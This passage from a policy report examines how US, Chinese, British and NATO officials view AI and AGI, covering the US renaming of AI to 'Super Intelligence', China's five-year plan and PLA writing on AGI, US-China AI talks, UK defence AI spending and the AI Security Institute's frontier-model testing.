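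Other critics object that the term already had a meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new name more aspirational than accurate. Vincent notes that the new name marks no new technological milestone.

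The renaming causes confusion in practice. If a Pentagon plan promised to "field Super Intelligence in every brigade by 2028", the drafters might mean software that predicts when a truck will break down, an assistant that writes reports, or a system more capable than any human staff. An official who wants to warn about superintelligence in the research sense now has to explain the difference first. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used the word for a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which is nothing like the government's definition.

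Different parts of the American government already use different names for AI. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Giella found that federal agencies mostly comply with the federal renaming, though not consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its project to secure the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced 12 projects to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of them have "AI" in their names. Wiley warns that federal language may also diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own rules. These inconsistencies make it harder to tell from leaders' documents what they value.

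The rename shows that Trump is enthusiastic about AI and cares a lot about how people describe it. He has said that anyone who still uses the term "artificial intelligence" is "the enemy". It doesn't show that he thinks superintelligence has arrived or that he is preparing for it. If he believed that, he would probably have changed budgets and programmes as well as titles, but the Pentagon made a point of announcing that its programmes would carry on as before.

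Kratsios's definition could make the name "Super Intelligence" more informative. If he limits it to models above some level of general ability, officials will have to decide which systems qualify, and the law will distinguish general AI from narrow systems such as truck detectors. If he only replaces one term with the other, agencies will have no better way to tell these technologies apart.

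## China's party leadership and its military

In September 2026 the White House announced that China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" too, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But China still called it AI in its list of the results. Chinese leaders' vocabulary causes as much confusion as Trump's, but their plans are fairly consistent. The Communist Party and the state treat AI mainly as a general-purpose technology to spread through the economy, and mention general AI only briefly. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Party, mostly writes about AI as a way to fight faster and buys it for particular military tasks. However, two scholars at the PLA's top academy have argued that AGI would be much more than a better component for weapons.

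### Promoting AI like electricity

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the country's first national AI plan in July 2017 and wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. One of the plan's principles was that military and civilian researchers should share resources and turn each other's discoveries into products. The plan can show whether China's leaders expected AI to matter in a few industries or in nearly all of them, but it is too old to show what they think of general-purpose models.

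In *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, Jeffrey Ding (2022) looked for the answer in how officials carried out the plan. China usually promotes an industry such as aircraft by setting self-sufficiency targets, backing two or three national champions and relying on military demand. Ding argued that this approach is wrong for a general-purpose technology. A company that develops a learning algorithm doesn't have the data of every hospital, bank and factory that might use it, so the benefits come only if knowledge moves freely between the developer and thousands of users. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has good reason to keep its designs secret.

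Ding found that Chinese officials had departed from their usual methods in three ways:

- *Openness.* They encouraged companies to use open-source AI software, which anyone can copy and change, although a government white paper counted 66% of the world's developers of it in the United States.
- *Many winners.* The science ministry named four companies to a "national team" for AI in 2017, and had expanded it to 15 by August 2019. It also let smaller companies apply to join.
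- *Civilian leadership.* The PLA bought some AI, such as machine translation for intelligence work, but private companies drove the technology's development.

The third finding matches the history of electricity. The US Army wired its coastal forts for direct current until 1898, then gradually changed to alternating current because civilian power companies had chosen it. Ding argues that armed forces usually have to adapt to general-purpose technologies that civilians develop, rather than the reverse.

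The evidence on openness is more mixed. Officials also promoted Gitee, a Chinese alternative to the American code-sharing site GitHub, and hoped that Chinese software for building AI would displace American products. They had little success. In a 2021 survey of 1,578 students and researchers in computer vision, more than 70% of those with jobs in the field used PyTorch, which Facebook developed, and only 6.5% had used any Chinese equivalent. Officials wanted both openness and self-reliance, but at that time openness prevailed because of developers' habits.

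Ding finished the paper in December 2022, two months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China and days after ChatGPT appeared. He warned that the trends he described might not last, and China's desire for self-reliance has grown much stronger since. His main finding has held up better, because the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is even more clearly about diffusion. It calls for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are targets for use, and a government that mainly wanted to build the world's most capable model would presumably also have set capability targets.

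The targets also address the weakness Ding identified, that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. But officials may meet the targets without gaining much. A factory manager who buys a phone with an AI assistant adds to the adoption rate, even if the factory runs as before.

### The plan for 2026 to 2030

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the country's 15th five-year plan in March 2026. It is the first plan since general-purpose models became popular and since the American chip restrictions, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Officials use these plans to decide what to fund and whom to promote, so the plans are stronger evidence than speeches.

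China's planners want to use AI in almost every part of Chinese life. In Euclera's English translation, they promise to extend AI Plus to science, industry, consumption and public welfare. They want AI to help breed crops, forecast wind farm output, tutor pupils and assist doctors in small clinics. They also want to build scientific models, research platforms and datasets, much as Trump does with the Genesis Mission. They say they aim to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", an advantage that comes from using AI rather than from owning the best model.

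The sections on computing have the same priorities. The planners want cheaper computing for small and medium-sized companies and a national system to match supply with demand. They promise only feasibility studies for the "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters that a race to build the most capable model would require.

Outside specialists mostly agree with this reading. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology instead of concentrating only on the frontier. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati goes further and argues that Chinese leaders consider AI unlike any other general-purpose technology. She expects them to bet heavily on robots in particular, and warns that this much enthusiasm doesn't guarantee success.

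This is the capacity-to-innovate argument, and Chinese planners apply it more widely than anyone in Washington has. Some of the emphasis on the economy is to be expected in a plan for economic and social development. For the military, the plan instead gives priority to the PLA's transition to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned systems and networked information, according to Janes.

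### Half a sentence on general AI

The planners mention general AI once in their section on models. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and swarms, they add that China will be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in Euclera's translation. They don't define general AI or give a date or budget for it.

China's leaders may not mean AGI, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also refer to any AI with many uses. *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes an earlier mention at a 2023 session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development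 to be a part of 5 year plan* objects that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

The planners probably had in mind a future system more ambitious than today's chatbots, although it might fall well short of AGI by most definitions. A few lines later, they call for developing "general-purpose large language models" alongside models for particular industries. Companies already sell general-purpose models, so the planners would not need to explore pathways towards them.

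The planners are also noncommittal about how to reach general AI. Trivium China takes the word "exploring" to mean that Beijing isn't convinced that building ever larger models is the only route, and may not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept. The rest of the document supports this reading, since it describes all ten of its projects for emerging industries, including hydrogen, batteries and large aircraft, in more detail than general AI.

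### What the PLA means by "intelligentized" warfare

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages according to its main technology. "Mechanized" forces rely on engines and armour, and "informatized" forces on computers and communications. In "intelligentized" forces, AI helps people understand the situation and decide what to do, and increasingly operates weapons. In his reports to the 2017 and 2022 Party congresses, Xi Jinping called for faster progress towards this stage.

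The stages overlap, and the PLA has not finished the earlier ones. In their 2019 white paper, defence officials described intelligentized war as only just emerging, and by late 2020 they wanted to develop all three kinds of force together. The official deadline for a fully modern military is 2035.

PLA theorists also think of war as a contest between operational systems. A missile battery, for example, needs a radar to find the target, a data link to pass on its position, a command post to approve the shot and a launcher to fire. The PLA wants to disrupt all these parts at once so that the enemy's whole system stops working, rather than destroy the launchers one by one.

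Part of the appeal is that an attacker can prevent the battery from completing a shot most of the time without destroying any of its four parts. If each part works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the battery can complete a shot about 66% of the time (0.9^4). Reducing only the launcher's reliability to 70% lowers this to 51%. Using jamming, hacking and air strikes to reduce all four parts to 70% lowers it to 24%.

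To attack this way, commanders must know how the enemy's system fits together and coordinate many actions within minutes. Chinese theorists expect AI to help by giving early warning, suggesting decisions, allocating weapons and keeping every unit working from the same information, so that the PLA can act before its enemy understands the situation. Some also want to use AI to manipulate what enemy commanders and civilians believe.

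The PLA started with the same problem that Project Maven was meant to solve for the Pentagon. A 2018 Chinese assessment found that the armed forces had plenty of surveillance equipment but lacked the AI tools to process what it collected. The PLA could achieve much of what its theorists call "intelligentized" by linking many narrow systems together, as Palantir does in Maven, even though the term sounds like AGI. Suggesting decisions across a whole campaign is harder and, like Hegseth's Agent Network, would probably need a general-purpose model.

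They also disagreed about what AI is. In a 2021 survey of Chinese state media, Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had no official consensus on AI's fundamental attributes. Doctrine depends on such a consensus, because an officer who considers AI a faster calculator will add it to the existing headquarters, while one who considers it a kind of decision-maker may want to redesign the headquarters around it. Most authors expected machines to assist human commanders, not replace them. The survey is five years old and could not cover today's large language models, so the PLA may have settled the question since.

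### What the PLA buys

Purchasing records are a useful check on theory because PLA units have to describe what they want in the contracts they publish. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, searched more than 66,000 records published in 2020 by PLA units and state-owned defence companies, and found 343 AI-related contracts, about one in 190. The largest group was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, especially drones. Others covered intelligence analysis, maintenance, electronic warfare, training simulations and target recognition.

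These are all specific military tasks, so the contracts fit the special-purpose argument well, but the PLA could hardly have bought anything else in 2020. The researchers estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This estimate is uncertain because the PLA doesn't publish its secret contracts and may, like the Pentagon, count software as part of the vehicle that carries it.

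McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups remained important, but many of the winners were private companies and civilian universities. This agrees with Ding's finding that the PLA depends on a technology that civilians lead. That dependence also gives the PLA a practical reason to care about the wider AI industry, whatever its officers think of AGI.

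The most interesting purchases are probably more recent than the 2020 contracts. In 2025 and 2026, PLA authors were writing about how to deploy DeepSeek's general-purpose models. Units that use these models only to summarise reports are using them as most people use GenAI.mil, but using them to plan operations would take the PLA beyond the tasks in those contracts.

### Two PLA scholars on war after AGI

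On 21 January 2025, the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published a full-page article called "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. The university trains the PLA's most senior commanders. The article uses the English abbreviation "AGI" throughout, and an editor's note defines it as intelligence on a par with that of humans, so the usual problem of translation barely arises.

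Rong and Hu wrote that many people believe large models are only "enabling" technologies, which make existing weapons smarter and operations more efficient but can't cause a true military revolution. They disputed this view, which is close to the special-purpose argument. Its supporters could point to cyberweapons, which many countries had once expected to transform war and which Rong and Hu agreed had been somewhat overrated.

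They replied that AGI is completely different. It would react faster and know more than people, which would make swarms of autonomous weapons very hard to defend against. "More importantly", it would speed up scientific and technological progress. They added that even today's uses of AI, from intelligence analysis to logistics, are too varied to dismiss as mere enhancements. They wanted the PLA to treat AGI as a priority in future operations.

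The part about science is the strongest because it gives a reason why a general system would matter more than the sum of its military uses. It applies the capacity-to-innovate argument to AGI and hints at a turning point. But Rong and Hu didn't explain how the acceleration would work or estimate when AGI might arrive. They also contradicted themselves by first treating large models as forerunners of AGI, then calling large language models "a representative form of AGI".

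Much of the article is about the dangers of AGI. Better intelligence might prevent wars caused by miscalculation, but Rong and Hu feared it could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI gives attackers the advantage, striking first becomes the best defence. AGI would also be easier to acquire than nuclear weapons, and countries that lag behind might deploy immature versions. Deterrence might not work, because a country loses much of the threat if it refuses to let AGI fire weapons. Allowing it to do so would entrust human lives to a machine. Rong and Hu asked whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and insisted that AI must remain under human control. They ended by urging readers to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

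Most of the article's points resemble Jim Mitre's five problems. The article appeared two months before Mitre presented them to the Senate, so concern about AGI was not confined to Washington.

This is only one article, but *PLA Daily* is the armed forces' own paper, and its editors check that articles are consistent with military and Party positions. Hu is a major general who designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, and Xi once signed an order commending him. It is therefore safe to conclude that senior PLA scholars understood the case for AGI by early 2025 and were allowed to make it in public.

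But the article appeared on page seven, in a forum for discussing military ideas, as part of a long-running series on intelligentized war. Editors print many ideas in such a forum that never become policy, and the authors raised more questions than they answered. In a more cautious afterword, the editor noted that people often believe they are 90% of the way to advanced AI when they have barely passed 10%. The article had no visible follow-up, and PLA authors spent the next year on practical matters such as using DeepSeek. It doesn't show that the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the PLA, has adopted the authors' view or even discussed it.

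### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Western analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI first. The answer affects American policy, because a US government commission on China and others have justified an American race to AGI by saying that China is racing to build it.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the US president from a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, describes the competition as "intense". It identifies the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI, and notes that the United States has no named programme of its own. It also credits China with better organisation and more electricity, about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022 against 4,439 in the United States. In an October 2025 piece for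 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Matthew Johnson similarly argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputed the idea of a race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China's leaders were directing an effort to build AGI and argued that talk of a race served the interests of Western companies. Kyle Chan reached a similar conclusion in *Does China Care About AGI?* (2026). He noted that Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI and that Xi didn't mention it at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI.

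Part of the disagreement is about words. Much of Johnson's evidence comes from documents that use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is often better translated as "general-purpose AI". The Special Competitive Studies Project writes of "AGI or 'intelligentization'" as if they were the same technology, which would make any Chinese effort to build smarter drones a pursuit of AGI.

The two institutes are better evidence, because they do aim at AGI in the stronger sense. But a government that funds AGI research among many other things isn't necessarily racing to build AGI, just as America's support for fusion research doesn't mean that it expects fusion power soon. Some private companies also aim at AGI in this sense. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said, "Our destination is AGI." But this shows what a founder wants and doesn't establish what China's military leaders think. American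 founders make similar statements, which don't establish the Pentagon's views either.

China's leaders have also made choices that would be odd in a race. Beijing has pressed AI laboratories to use Chinese hardware, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), published by the commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI. A government in a hurry would want its companies to buy every good chip they could get, because Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than American ones. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that the American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported comments made in November by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under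 licence because it was trying to develop its own. He thought Chinese chip makers were probably "many years behind".

Forgoing better chips now to be independent later makes much more sense for a country that expects AI to matter for decades than for one that expects the contest to end within a few years. But China's leaders could believe in a turning point and think it is far off, or they could fear that Washington would cut off the chips again when China most needed them.

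On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan are closer to the truth. China's leaders are interested in general AI and want to keep the option open, but they have focused their targets and political effort on adoption and self-reliance. The main weakness of this conclusion is that China could be pursuing AGI in secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that he can't see into China's defence sector, where a secret project would most likely be. China also has less computing power, which gives it good reason not to announce a race it might lose.

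### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China and the United States discussed AI at several meetings between September and November 2026. They held their first formal dialogue during trade talks in the United States, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement of it on 24 September. Bessent led the American preparations. Both governments therefore discussed AI through their economic officials, perhaps only because those officials were already meeting.

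Xi was in Washington for a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account afterwards. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of the eight. The two armed forces also agreed to finish a memorandum on communicating in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

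Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which he called one of the trip's major achievements. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention any such agreement. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

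| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology, September | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Regular talks, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Emergencies, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
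| Military decisions, November | The leaders agreed that people must always be involved | No agreement mentioned; Xi wants AI to stay under human control |

The September accounts match closely except on the name, so the dialogue and the channel are firm commitments. How the channel will work is much less clear. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The next round of talks had not yet taken place, and there has been no clear public sign of it since.

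The military agreement is harder to assess. It is plausible, because China told a UN arms control forum in 2021 that weapon systems must be under human control, and Xi's words in Shenzhen are compatible with Bessent's. But Bessent first said that people would be involved in "any military decisions", and later in the same interview mentioned only launching a "major military operation". The first version would apply to a drone that picks its own target in the last seconds of flight, while the second would allow that drone as long as a person had ordered the operation. China is a leading exporter of combat drones and the Pentagon wants far more of them, so both have reason to prefer the second version.

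Neither version requires anyone to believe in AGI, because a rule about who decides to attack also applies to narrow systems and would make just as much sense if models never improved again. The incident channel is more relevant to general AI, since officials intend it for accidents with advanced models. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They didn't define the term, and Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so they could have been talking about almost any kind of AI.

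The talks haven't reduced the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that they also took different positions on international AI governance the day they met.

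Bessent told CNBC that rivalry over AI would not affect the agreement on military decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put that agreement in writing and settle which decisions it covers.

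## Britain and NATO

In Britain, as in China, military and civilian officials have different priorities for AI. The Ministry of Defence wants AI mainly to find and strike targets faster. The AI Security Institute, a civilian body in the science department, tests frontier models. In November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. Judging the government only by its main military AI programme would greatly understate how much it cares about general AI.

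### The digital targeting web

In June 2025 the British government published the Strategic Defence Review, a ten-year plan for the armed forces. According to Whittaker's *AI and defence insights from the Strategic Defence Review 2025*, the review treats AI as a fundamental part of modern warfare that is expected to speed up decisions, support autonomous systems and make possible a "digital targeting web". This web is meant to connect sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (anything that can act on a target, such as a missile or a jammer).

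If a Royal Navy drone films a missile launcher on a coast today, the pictures might reach only the ship that launched the drone. If the launcher were out of range of the ship's weapons, the ship's officers would have to ask another service for help. With the web, software similar to Maven's would show a commander every aircraft, gun and jammer, from any service, that could deal with the launcher in time.

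RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London defence think tank, sensibly recommends that the Ministry of Defence publish its architecture and standards. If 20 types of sensor each work with one type of weapon, commanders have 20 combinations to choose from, but they have 400 if any sensor can work with any of 20 types of weapon. Building and maintaining 400 separate connections would be impractical. With a common standard, engineers need only 40, one for each system.

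Officials want the web to let British forces act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030. RUSI considers a second aim about as important, which is to get the ministry's scattered computer systems to work together by giving them a single job. The government promised a basic version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. The Army used it in a May 2026 exercise with hundreds of soldiers, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*. RUSI finds the foundations strong, but wants the web's leaders to have more budget authority and to test it at a realistic scale.

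Ministers justify the targeting web by saying it will make strikes faster, which closely fits the argument that leaders value narrow military AI rather than general AI. Like Maven, the web may still come to contain general-purpose models.

### What the defence budget pays for

The UK government announced more than £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025, in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. A year later, the government set aside £1.8 billion for it over four years in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). The table compares this with other spending in the plan.

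| Item, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All defence spending | £298 billion |
| Digital Backbone (networks, data and computing) | £5.5 billion |
| Drones and other autonomous systems | over £5 billion |
| Digital targeting web | £1.8 billion |
| Taskforce RAID (rapid AI projects for combat units) | £100 million |
| Project FRONTIER and other enablers | £100 million |
| AI to help land commanders make decisions | £80 million |
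| AI for underwater surveillance | £20 million |

The plan's section on AI gives separate prices for only the last four items. They total £300 million, about 0.1% of the defence budget and a sixth of the cost of the targeting web. The ministry will spend much more on AI within other programmes, including autonomous fighter jets. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, puts spending on military AI at more than £5 billion, presumably by counting some of those programmes. As with the Pentagon's budget, it is hard to tell from these totals how much goes to narrow systems and how much to general-purpose models.

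Taskforce RAID's work includes tasks for both narrow machine learning and more general AI. The head of the armed forces oversees it directly, and it has exemptions from the usual financial controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. It will tackle four tasks in sprints of six to nine months. Narrow machine learning could handle most of the work on two of them, drone swarms and interpreting radio and radar signals. The other two, combining intelligence reports and drafting military plans, suit a language model.

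Ministers also expect military AI to help the economy. They call their AI spending "pro-growth" and hope it will produce skills and technology for civilian firms. In the capacity-to-innovate argument, the benefits flow the other way, from the economy to the armed forces.

### Frontier models at the Ministry of Defence

In 2026 the ministry's leaders have discussed frontier models more openly than one would expect from the targeting web. On 10 June the defence secretary, John Healey, and four senior colleagues told all staff in the UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) that AI models had gone from basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence". They promised regular briefings on frontier AI and on what adversaries can do with it, an assessment of how AI changes deterrence, and access to frontier models "as soon as possible across all classifications".

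Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, who also signed the letter, gave a similar message to technology companies that month. In the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, he showed how fast models were improving by citing their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that academics wrote to measure AI progress. Models scored about 9% when the test appeared in January 2025, and one released the day before his speech scored almost 60%. His use of an academic exam suggests that he was interested in more than narrow military tasks such as recognising tanks, although he was also choosing an example that his audience would know.

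Neither the June letter nor the investment plan's section on AI mentions AGI. The closest phrase is "Transformational AI", which the section doesn't define. Researchers use a similar term, "transformative AI", for systems that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The plan gives £100 million to Project FRONTIER and other enablers to prepare for Transformational AI. But the MOD describes Project FRONTIER as a way to provide "decision support applications", which sounds much more like ordinary software for headquarters. An MOD procurement notice for what appears to be the same programme estimated its first contracts at only about £8 million. So the money is weak evidence that the MOD is preparing for AGI.

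The letter also shows how much Britain depends on the United States. Healey and his colleagues wanted Washington's help in getting access to American frontier models. This is in tension with a March 2026 directive that classified AI as critical to national security and told departments to prioritize British suppliers, as CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports. A department can buy British drone software, but the leading general-purpose models are American. The ministry evidently wants those models enough to accept depending on the United States for them.

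It is less certain that these promises will survive changes of minister. Healey resigned soon after signing the letter. His successor, Dan Jarvis, signed the investment plan before Wes Streeting replaced him. Andy Burnham also took over from Keir Starmer as prime minister.

### The institute that tests frontier models

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to civilian ministers. The government set it up in November 2023. Two years later it had tested more than 30 leading models and shared the results mostly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

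The AI Security Institute chooses subjects "critical to national security and public safety", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Hacking is the clearest example. Among other things, the institute measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete without help, usually based on the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 it reported that for a narrow set of hacking tasks, this length had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster.

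The December report found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, while the defence leaders' letter claimed that AI capabilities were doubling every four. Over two years, the first rate produces an eightfold increase and the second a 64-fold one. The letter gave no source, and "capabilities" in general have no unit that could double, so the institute's narrower claim is more useful for planning.

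In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent Chinese open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this continues, a hacking skill that first appears in a closely guarded American model could be available to criminals and hostile states in about half a year. British defenders would have that long to fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

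The institute gave its most serious warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

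Burnham took up the warning on 30 November, saying in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also plans to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

Burnham, like people who make the turning-point argument, thinks AI may soon automate AI research. They usually worry about which country will do this first, while he worries that nobody will be in control. He therefore wants common rules and independent checks on developers, whereas the US commission on China proposed a national project to win the race. Britain has little chance of winning that race, which may make common rules more attractive to its leaders.

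Burnham also told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that one had probably hit the work and pensions department. Such counts depend on investigators recognising AI's role, which is often hard to prove. The government's latest budget provides £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier models, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is more than the four AI items in the defence plan combined, but the government hasn't published how much of it is for testing.

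The AI Security Institute's main weakness is that it can't force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on companies' goodwill and argue that its early access to new models is under threat. Testing in the United States is also voluntary, but the US government has more influence over companies based there. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute's staff offer to help write technical standards but rule out imposing requirements on developers.

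### Where the two sides meet

The June letter is the best public evidence of contact between the defence leaders and the institute. In it, the leaders promised to work with the institute to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". The letter doesn't include a budget or deadline for this work.

Testing a general-purpose model in full would be very difficult. To be 95% confident that a model fails at a task less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 consecutive trials without a failure (0.99^300 is about 0.05). That takes a few hours for a truck detector, which has only one task. If staff use a general-purpose model for 50 tasks, testers need 15,000 trials, and they must repeat them whenever the supplier releases a new version. Each trial also has to resemble real use, which is harder to arrange for a campaign plan than for a photograph. The ministry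 therefore has a practical reason to want the institute's help, since few other British bodies have as much experience of testing general-purpose models.

Information probably already flows between the UK's AI Security Institute and national security bodies. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings inform its work with "national security partners", but doesn't name them. They could include the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

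Little else is public, and there is no clear sign that the two sides share staff or have completed a joint project, though much of the work would be classified. Burnham's new committee could lead them to work more closely together if the defence secretary sits on it.

### NATO's strategy and its purchases

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in 2021, lists six principles for using AI responsibly: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reduction of bias. The principles apply to any kind of AI, although in 2021 that meant narrow machine learning in practice.

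NATO was more specific in its revised strategy of July 2024, describing AI as "becoming a general-purpose technology" and singling out generative AI, which can write text and computer code and produce realistic images. Members agreed that the alliance should use such tools as soon as possible where they apply. A NATO page lists the 2021 and 2024 documents as its current AI strategies.

The phrase "general-purpose technology" suggests that NATO's members accept the comparison with electricity, but NATO has less reason than a national government to act on it. It doesn't run schools, power grids or research budgets, so it could do little even if all its members believed that AI mattered most for its effect on economic growth. Its strategy naturally concentrates on adopting AI responsibly for defence.

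NATO's best-known AI purchase is military too. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations. The purchase shows that commanders wanted help with intelligence, planning and targeting, but not whether they wanted general AI, because Maven combines detectors with language models. Members buy most of NATO's equipment themselves, so the alliance's own purchases are a poor guide to what its 32 governments value.

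### When a defence ministry says nothing

A defence ministry may say nothing about general AI because another part of government handles it. The British government has been testing frontier models since 2023, and its prime minister has warned about self-improving AI. Both would be true even if the Ministry of Defence had never mentioned frontier models. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A study of the French or Japanese armed forces' views of AI would therefore need to check those bodies' budgets and findings before concluding that the government isn't interested.

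But a division of labour explains a defence ministry's silence on general AI only if the other department has staff and money for the work and its findings reach the people who plan for war. Britain clearly meets the first condition. The evidence for the second is weaker, because defence leaders didn't promise to work with the institute until June 2026, more than two years after it opened. In a country with no such institute, a defence ministry's silence is stronger evidence that leaders don't consider general AI important.

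## What officers and officials say they believe

Because strategies and budgets are compromises among many people, surveys, interviews and professional essays are better evidence of individual views. They suggest that many American security specialists expect AGI within about ten years, but that most still see AI's value to security in particular tasks, such as defending networks and analysing intelligence.

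### A survey that asked about AGI

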